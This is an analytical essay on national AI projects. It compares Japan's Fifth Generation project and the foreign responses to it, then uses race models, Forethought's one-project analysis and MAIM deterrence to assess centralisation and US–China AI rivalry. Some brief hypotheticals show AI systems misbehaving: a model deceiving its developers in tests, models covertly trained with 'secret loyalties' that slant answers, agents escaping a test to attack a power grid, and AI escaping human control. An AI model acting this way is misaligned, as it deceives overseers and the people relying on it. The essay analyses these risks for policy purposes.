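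The institute also bet on parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The two ideas seemed compatible because different processors could test different rules at the same time. However, a program that follows every possible line of reasoning soon has too many to manage. ICOT's parallel language therefore used "committed choice", in which the machine tests the conditions of several rules at once, picks one whose conditions hold, and drops the rest.

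This made programs run efficiently, but programmers had to do by hand some of the work that logic programming was supposed to do for them. For example, a program that plans a train journey might find two rules that apply, one for going through Nagoya and one for going through Kanazawa. An ordinary logic program that tried Nagoya and found the line closed would go back and try Kanazawa, but a committed-choice program could not do so unless the programmer had written that search into it.

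### The cost and the result

The project received only about half of the planned state money, measured in yen. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, reported that in 1981 the Japanese government had announced about $450 million in seed money, which companies would match or perhaps double. At the 1981 exchange rate of about 230 yen to the dollar, $450 million was roughly 100 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's cost as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. The dollar figures are close because the yen rose sharply during the 1980s.

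ICOT and the companies built the hardware they had promised. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, lists five models of the "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors. The museum calls the system the fastest and largest of its time for processing knowledge, though few others were building such machines.

Customers did not want the Fifth Generation machines. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, a Korean newspaper feature, reports that even free software from MITI attracted little interest, and that the government withdrew its funding in 1992. The feature is late and rather hostile, but its description of the commercial failure is not in dispute. The machines needed an unfamiliar programming language and had few practical programs. Meanwhile, ordinary processors were getting faster every year, because manufacturers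 could spread the cost of improving them over millions of personal computers and workstations. A company could run its AI software on one of these computers and also use it for accounts.

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the US government announced the Strategic Computing programme, which spent $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the dollar cost of the Japanese project. The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA originally paid them to write it, but they insisted on reaching their own conclusions and finished the book after the funding ended.

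Their account suggests that the idea did not come from Japan. Robert Kahn agreed to run DARPA's computing office in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement, on the condition that he get a bigger budget. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. Cooper, his boss, came to think that the Fifth Generation would be useful for getting money from Congress but was not a major threat to the United States.

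The drafts of the plan support this reading. In September 1982 Kahn cited competition with Japan to justify spending $648 million to $730 million over six years. He said Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main external threat in the drafts, though Kahn still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), asks for about $600 million over five years and does not mention Japan. It bases its case on military needs and proposes a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Kahn's core programme of chips, computer designs and AI remained through all these changes, which suggests that the foreign threat served to justify the research more than it motivated it.

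Still, some of the fear was real, and it probably affected how much money the programme got and how quickly. Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, was particularly worried about the Japanese project. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book on the Japanese challenge by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, was required reading on Capitol Hill. Roland and Shiman write that many members of Congress found Japan more alarming than the Soviet Union. They consider it futile to guess whether the programme would have existed without the Japanese announcement. I suspect Kahn would have got more money anyway, given the Reagan administration's military build-up, but perhaps not a billion dollars.

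### MCC and Alvey

The evidence that Japan prompted the reaction is stronger for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said he "got on the horn and started screaming" when he learned of the Japanese plan, and wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in early 1982, within months of the announcement. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies, which shared the cost of research on chip packaging, software, computer design and computer-aided manufacturing.

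MCC's members had other reasons to fear Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. This record made the Fifth Generation plan believable. The Pentagon had already started a $320.5 million programme to improve military chips in 1979. MCC shows that a state programme can provoke private companies abroad as well as governments. Many of its founding members did not want government money because of the red tape, but they wanted protection from competition law, which Congress gave to such consortia in 1984.

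Japan's influence is clearest in Britain. In October 1981 a British government mission attended the Tokyo conference where Japan presented the project, and discussed whether Britain should join. This led to a separate British programme, named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that designed it. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by a member of the team that evaluated Alvey, states that the programme was conceived as a response to the Japanese project, whose work on parallel computing seemed to threaten British industry.

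Britain took a different approach from ICOT. Ministers rejected a proposal that the state pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, because they feared the work might drift away from what industry needed. The government told Parliament that companies had to pay half of their own costs and share their results with their partners (Hansard, 1983). By July 1985 it had allocated £133 million of its £200 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

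| Programme | Money | Who paid | Role of the Japanese project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | $1 billion, 1983–1993 | US Defense Department | Helped to sell a plan that Kahn already wanted |
| MCC | $300 million over about eight years | Member companies | One of the causes, along with Japan's success in chips |
| Alvey | £350 million planned over five years | £200 million from the state, the rest from industry | Main cause |

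At the exchange rate of the time, Alvey's £350 million was worth a little over $500 million. The three programmes together cost about $1.8 billion, more than four times the cost of the Japanese project. Not all of that spending can be attributed to the Japanese project, since Strategic Computing accounts for more than half of it and has the weakest causal link to Japan.

### Did central direction lock in the wrong choice?

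Japan's experience seems to show that a state can commit a whole national effort to the wrong technology. ICOT chose logic programming at the start and was still building machines for it ten years later. It hedged by building five different models, but all were designed to run the same kind of program. A company that doubted the approach could have pursued an alternative only outside the project.

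The American programme is a useful check on this explanation, because DARPA spread its money over many universities and companies and had no single technical design, yet it also made poor bets. It bought researchers special computers for LISP, a programming language popular in AI, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. It relied heavily on expert systems, which imitate specialists by following hundreds or thousands of rules, and these proved disappointing. Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, and Kahn failed to see how important the personal computer would become.

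The wrong choices therefore cannot all be due to central direction, since many of the best AI researchers in both countries believed in rules and logic. But DARPA could change course more easily. It soon gave its researchers the workstations they needed. When Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in 1987, he cut support for expert systems and backed parallel computers, which were making better progress. By the early 1990s DARPA had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing.

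That flexibility had drawbacks. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long, and some researchers waited for components that never arrived. The comparison involves only two programmes, which differed in much more than their degree of central control, so it supports the fairly modest conclusion that a central project makes a widely shared mistake harder to abandon.

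The project's defenders reply that commercial sales are the wrong test. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers who worked on it, and those on loan from competing companies took their experience of parallel computing back to their employers. Even Roland and Shiman, who do not think Japan overtook the United States, accept that the project contributed significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure. Its designers were also right that AI would need many processors working at once, although modern AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers rather than test logical rules.

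This reply rebuts the claim that Japan wasted all its money, but not the criticism of ICOT's technical choice. Strategic Computing also trained researchers and advanced parallel computing, without tying them to one style of programming. Alvey may have had some of the same benefits, and it let companies choose more of the projects.

### Did the announcement provoke rivals?

MCC, Alvey and the European programme ESPRIT were all under way or had government approval by the end of 1983, long before anyone knew whether the Japanese machines would work. Their founders were reacting to an announced plan and a budget, and the Japanese project failed only after they had made their decisions. *Project START*, a paper in a leading computing journal, describes the three programmes as responses to "Japan's challenge".

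The Pentagon used the Japanese project to win money for military AI, even though the project was civilian and open to foreigners. But an announcement by a country with a weaker record in electronics might have had much less effect, so the case does not show that every national AI programme will provoke others.

Garvey (2020) goes further in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, writing that the announcement started a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. "Arms race" seems too strong. In a race, each side speeds up in response to the other, but Japan's government did not raise its spending to match the Americans, and spent less than it had planned. Some of the supposed rivals were also on good terms. In 1985 a British delegation from Alvey visited ICOT, whose managers then came to Britain, according to another entry in Hansard. There is good evidence that one national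 programme can set off others, but it does not show the repeated escalation that "race" implies.

### How far the comparison reaches

The main difference between the 1980s and today is the amount of private money in AI. By 1979, American companies paid for most computer research and the government's share had fallen to 15 per cent, but companies invested little in AI. A government could therefore become a leading funder of AI for about $100 million a year, the average annual cost of Strategic Computing. The yearly investment promised for OpenAI's Stargate venture alone is about a thousand times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

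In the 1980s a state that chose the wrong approach to AI had few private competitors to show it a better one, and the companies whose machines overtook ICOT's mostly sold ordinary computers. Private AI developers would soon overtake a government that made the same mistake today, unless it had merged them into its own project. A new national programme would also do less to stimulate foreign interest in AI, because companies and governments abroad are already spending heavily on it.

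The military stakes also differ. Japan was an American ally, and few people in 1982 thought its computers would give it a decisive weapon. The main fear was of losing markets and technological leadership, and the US government could respond by funding research. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a government would react if it believed a hostile state was close to building superintelligence.

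## How a single national project would affect an AI race

Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted rival programmes abroad, but few people in the 1980s feared that a careless winner might cause a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which a careless winner can cause one. The model includes the number of competitors, which a national project would reduce, and the hostility between them, which it might increase.

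### Ability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

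Suppose μ is 1. A team with ability 0.7 and safety 0.8 scores −0.1, while a weaker team with ability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1. The weaker team wins by taking more risk, and its AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If μ were 10, differences in ability would usually affect the scores much more than reducing safety could.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

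In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Imagine that every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

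s = μ/(ne)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Teams in a crowded race are careless because each will probably lose, and a losing team's poor safety does no harm.

### Fewer teams, more hostility

With μ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of 1/(5 × 0.4), or 0.5. If mergers cut the number of teams to two and enmity stayed at 0.4, the remaining teams would choose complete safety. But if the mergers also raised enmity to 1, the two teams would choose a safety level of 1/(2 × 1), which is still 0.5.

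Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two teams, 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

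In the version of the race model where every team knows every other team's ability, merging five fairly friendly teams into two hostile ones makes a disaster more likely. The strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as it can without letting the second team catch up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

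Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects as one way to build trust between nations. A national project would merge companies within one country, which probably mind each other's success less than a foreign rival's. Suppose two countries each have two developers, and every developer has an enmity of 0.1 towards its compatriot and 0.7 towards each foreign developer, an average of 0.5. By the same reasoning as before, the four teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If each country merges its pair, the two remaining teams have an enmity of 0.7 towards each other and choose a safety level of about 0.71. But if the mergers make the countries more hostile and enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls back to 0.5.

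### What the model leaves out

When teams merge in the model, the new team gets a random ability from the same range as before, so pooling chips and researchers does not make it stronger. In practice, the strength gained by pooling them is a main reason for a national project. The model also does not represent the passage of time. Teams choose their safety level once, whereas a real project with a long lead could stop for six months and then continue.

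In the model, nobody outside the teams can intervene either. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one reader proposed adding a government regulator. The discussion also raises the possibility that AI must be safe in some respects to work at all, in which case precautions would sometimes help a team win. The model counts any working AI as a success, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

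In a separate RAND model, governments decide whether to accelerate AGI development by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks. According to a RAND newsletter, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races because it fears the other will, though both would be better off going slowly. But if both governments believed AGI was dangerous enough, neither would want to race even if the other did.

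These models can show which factors matter, but not whether a merger of American companies would make China more hostile, or by how much. Estimating that requires judgements about the two governments.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed comparison of a single project with several. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western (in practice, mostly American) AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Only one organisation would then carry out pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Strict licensing of several companies would not count as centralising.

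Centralising AI development would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. One reader replied that companies had shared little safety research of practical use, and that some had published no safety policy at all. In a later comment, the writer, apparently Davidson, said he had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

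How a single American project would affect racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A bigger lead gives the United States more time to be careful, so speeding up American development now could allow it to go more slowly later. Pooling the companies' chips might provide that lead, but Davidson and Hadshar list several things that could cancel it out. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own companies, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

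Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, and merging its AI projects adds six months to that lead. If bureaucracy slows the merged project by two months and China gains five by merging its own projects, the lead falls to 11 months, and the race is more hostile than before. The US merger could also make it politically harder to use those months for safety, because the government would have justified it as a way of beating China.

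China may not be able to recover that much, because the United States has far more compute to pool, as it does in *AI 2027*. Davidson and Hadshar accept that they could be wrong because China lacks compute, but they still expect a merger to intensify the race, mainly because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights. The foreign reactions to Japan's project make an early response from China plausible, though it might not be effective.

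Some of the essay's readers thought the largest effect would be a much slower American project. One compared it with nuclear fusion research, where he thought progress had nearly stopped after governments put most of their money into one type of reactor, the tokamak. Another replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics, so centralisation may have been a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. A slower project would make it harder to beat China but leave more time for safety research. The author who replied accepted that favouring a slowdown for the sake of safety was reasonable, but preferred deliberate work on safety to a general loss of competence.

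### Stealing the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on security, and the government's best protection. A commenter illustrated the advantage with invented numbers. If spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance at each of three companies because they must divide their effort, they have a 70 per cent chance of stealing from at least one company. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that each company's model is as valuable as the single project's.

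Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more determined attacks, because China would learn from its existence how much importance Washington attaches to AGI. The project could also grow to have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project of 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to recruit from.

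In discussion of the essay, one author expected the government to be able to protect between two and five projects at level 4, and perhaps level 5, of RAND's five-level security scale. If that is right, security is a poor reason for a merger. But by most accounts companies were still well below that standard, and nobody has shown that the government could bring several of them up to it quickly. Davidson and Hadshar say they are not experts on this, so it is one of the more likely ways their conclusion could be wrong.

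### Concentration of power

The main argument against a single project is that too few people would control the most powerful technology. With several developers, customers can switch between them, and experts at one company can expose abuses at another. Competition also gives each developer a reason to sell its best models. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the officials who work with it, while everyone else used much weaker ones.

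Davidson and Hadshar are particularly worried about a coup. A few leaders could secretly train the national model to favour them. When an army officer asked it whether an order was legal, or an official asked it to check an election result, it would subtly slant its answer towards what those leaders wanted. Davidson and Hadshar call such hidden biases "secret loyalties". Several companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties, but few qualified outsiders would be available to check a single project's model. However, fierce competition might make it easier for a chief executive to skip internal checks.

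A government could limit these dangers when it sets up the project. It could have the project train and test the base model, then let many companies adapt it and sell the results. It could also legally bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a company with competitors has to keep selling its services to survive, whereas a monopoly could stop as soon as its leaders or the government changed the policy. The oversight committee in *AI 2027* has the same weakness, since its members can change the rules that restrain them.

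A single project could instead make power less concentrated. If several American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slow national project might leave China with enough power to prevent that. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility but give it little weight.

### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think it matters more whether projects are well run than whether a country has one or several.

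Their guess depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many other estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would be a mistake if the original risk were 10 per cent, because it would prevent two points of risk and add three, but clearly worthwhile at 50 per cent, where it would prevent ten. The break-even point is 15 per cent. People who agree about everything else in the essay can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

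Some critics think separate projects are dangerous even without a race. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control, five projects have about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will. The added risk matters most if attack is easier than defence, so that one hostile AI can do more harm than several well-behaved ones can prevent.

One argument for having several projects is that a single careful company could help all the others, by discovering a reliable safety method or by proving that the usual ones fail. Separate projects also make more attempts at making AI safe, and a hostile AI with no equals could be worse than one that faces several well-behaved systems. This argument is persuasive while AI systems are too weak to cause a global disaster, since people can still learn from each failure. Its author accepted that the balance could easily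 reverse once AI became superhuman.

### Time to be careful

The strongest argument for a single project is that it could pause development, which Aschenbrenner thought competing companies would find hard. If tests showed a new model deceiving its developers, and finding the cause took six months, a national project with a year's lead over China could pause for that long and still be ahead. It could also use each safe model for research on controlling the next one.

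This advantage depends on whether the lead is real and whether the people in charge are willing to use it. In *AI 2027*, the American leaders have reason to stop, but in one of the two endings they vote to continue. A reader of the Forethought essay abandoned the idea of a national project because he expected President Trump to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers. The argument for caution therefore supports a project under particular leaders and rules, and a government might build something different once it had permission to merge the companies.

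Most of the benefit of a single project may be available without merging companies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. One critic replied that controls this strict would amount to centralisation. They would concentrate the power to halt AI development, but several companies would still own models, sell them and employ experts who could expose one another. If the aim is to gain time, giving a central body the power to stop training looks like a better first step than creating a single owner. It would also be easier to reverse, because a government cannot easily rebuild five companies after merging their staff and data centres.

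### Deterrence by sabotage

Other countries might not give a national project time to be careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred the Cold War superpowers from attacking each other.

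In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) identify the danger point as "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their own successors without people. A small lead could then quickly become a huge one, and the leading country might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not trust an American promise to use such a system peacefully, so it would have a reason to act before the system was finished. American allies might too, if they feared that nobody could control it.

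Sabotage could start with a cyberattack that spoiled a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, sabotage works by stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and gradually add inspections.

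*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals are unlikely to let one country build it unopposed. A single giant site would be an obvious target. But foreign governments would also know where to look, so they might be less afraid of surprises.

A government would have to trade off security against stable deterrence, because the strong defences that Aschenbrenner wants against theft would also make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against defences that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

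### Would the threat work?

The deterrence argument requires each country to know roughly how close the other is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they often won't. Satellite images can reveal data centres but not better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might mistake a Chinese cloud-computing programme for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough.

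Uncertainty can also make both sides want to strike first. If Washington thinks Beijing is about to attack American data centres, it may attack Chinese ones first, and Beijing can reason the same way. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks very similar to spying to steal its secrets, so efforts to reduce uncertainty may increase hostility.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. This is partly right, since governments have long spied on and sabotaged one another. But a published doctrine could make an attack on a data centre seem more legitimate, and a government could act on the doctrine with poor intelligence. Nobody has shown that their proposal would reduce mistakes by more than it encourages attacks, as it needs to.

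Critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, also doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival. They argue that a country that stops voluntarily loses much the same thing as one whose AI project is destroyed as punishment for racing, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the rival would still have to spend money on defence and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. These effects make delay more likely than lasting restraint. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence would slow progress but not halt it permanently.

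Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the threat of sabotage would be needed, since the United States and China have been only months apart in AI. Recursive self-improvement could widen that gap. David Abecassis warns that the process might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite forecasts of months to years. According to *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI, deterrence requires that a rival can detect dangerous progress and stop it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. The disagreement about speed makes it hard to know how much progress should prompt a rival to act.

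Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance, along with resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making countries and their AI industries more resilient. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent one. For a government considering a national project, this favours spare data centres, strong cyber defences and several capable developers over a single site that a rival could destroy. The strategy works only if the first country to build superintelligence does not gain an overwhelming advantage.

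### Fear of a secret project

A government may centralise because it believes a rival has already done so in secret. Officials can always say that a well-hidden project would leave no evidence. Michael Kuiken similarly urged the US-China Commission not to wait for proof that China was ahead.

Finding no sign of a secret national project is some evidence that there isn't one. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that China has secretly merged its leading AI companies. They estimate that their spies would find no sign of a merger 50 per cent of the time if it had happened, and 90 per cent of the time if it had not, with false alarms accounting for the other 10 per cent. If the spies find nothing, the chance of a merger falls to about 6 per cent. The chance would fall much less for a small military project, which is easier to hide.

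Precautions can also create the threat they are meant to guard against, as the Cairo Review warned about much milder controls. If Washington moved its best researchers to a closed site because it suspected a Chinese project, Beijing might build a closed site of its own, which Washington would take as proof that its suspicion had been right.

A country can prepare for a rival's possible secret AI project without starting a race. It can protect the model weights of several companies, pay for better intelligence on foreign AI and pass a law that allows a merger in a specified emergency. Compared with starting a national project immediately, these steps would lose some time if the secret project turned out to be real, but they are much less likely to provoke a rival into starting one.

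### Chip controls and the incentive to merge

American export controls affect China's incentive to centralise in two opposite ways. A shortage of chips makes pooling them more useful, because separate companies may have too few for a frontier model. But a severe enough shortage makes even a merged project too weak to compete. Forethought considers only the second effect when it suggests that China might lack the compute to respond to an American merger.

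Suppose a frontier model needs 100,000 chips. If China has 500,000, five companies can each train one, and the government gains little by merging them. If export controls reduce the supply to 150,000, only one company can train a frontier model, so the government has a strong reason to choose that company or pool the chips. If the supply falls to 50,000, even a merger would not provide enough. The leadership could then accept being behind, look for methods that need less compute, or try to steal or sabotage the American models. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country without hope of catching up may prefer war.

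Real companies can train for longer on fewer chips or rent chips abroad, so there is no exact threshold. But the example suggests that moderate controls could do more to encourage a Chinese national project than very weak or very strict ones. China had not visibly merged its leading companies by late 2026 despite years of controls, so scarcity alone has not been enough to cause a merger. An American merger would give Beijing a reason to want its own, and tighter controls would make a Chinese merger more useful, so Washington should be wary of combining the two.

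### Inspection and the US–China dialogue

Inspectors could reduce some of this fear by checking where advanced chips are and what they are used for in large data centres. If Washington suspected that a cluster in China was training a secret model, inspectors might confirm that it was running ordinary commercial services. They would find it much harder to detect a new algorithm or a second project at an undeclared site. A single national project might be easier to inspect than a dozen companies, if its government let inspectors in.

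In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, knowing more about every team's ability generally makes a race more dangerous. A leader who learns that the second team is close takes less care. Inspections would therefore help most if they enforced an agreement, such as a limit on training, rather than only revealing who was ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors recognise that coordinated teams could agree to take more care than they would choose separately. Inspections would give each side reason to believe the other was keeping the agreement.

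In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither statement, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, provides for inspections or limits on development.

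On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries would continue to compete.

If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked an American power grid, Beijing could use the incident channel to quickly tell Washington that it had not ordered the attack. The Americans would have to decide whether to believe it, but they would at least have an explanation other than an act of war. Sharing test methods could make models safer without revealing how capable each country's best model is, although sharing tests of hacking skills would be sensitive.

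The dialogue would affect centralisation more if each government promised to give notice before merging its leading developers or moving them to a closed site. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and either side could break it in an emergency. But it would make an announced merger less alarming and lead to worse consequences for a government caught hiding one, and it would require far less trust than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.
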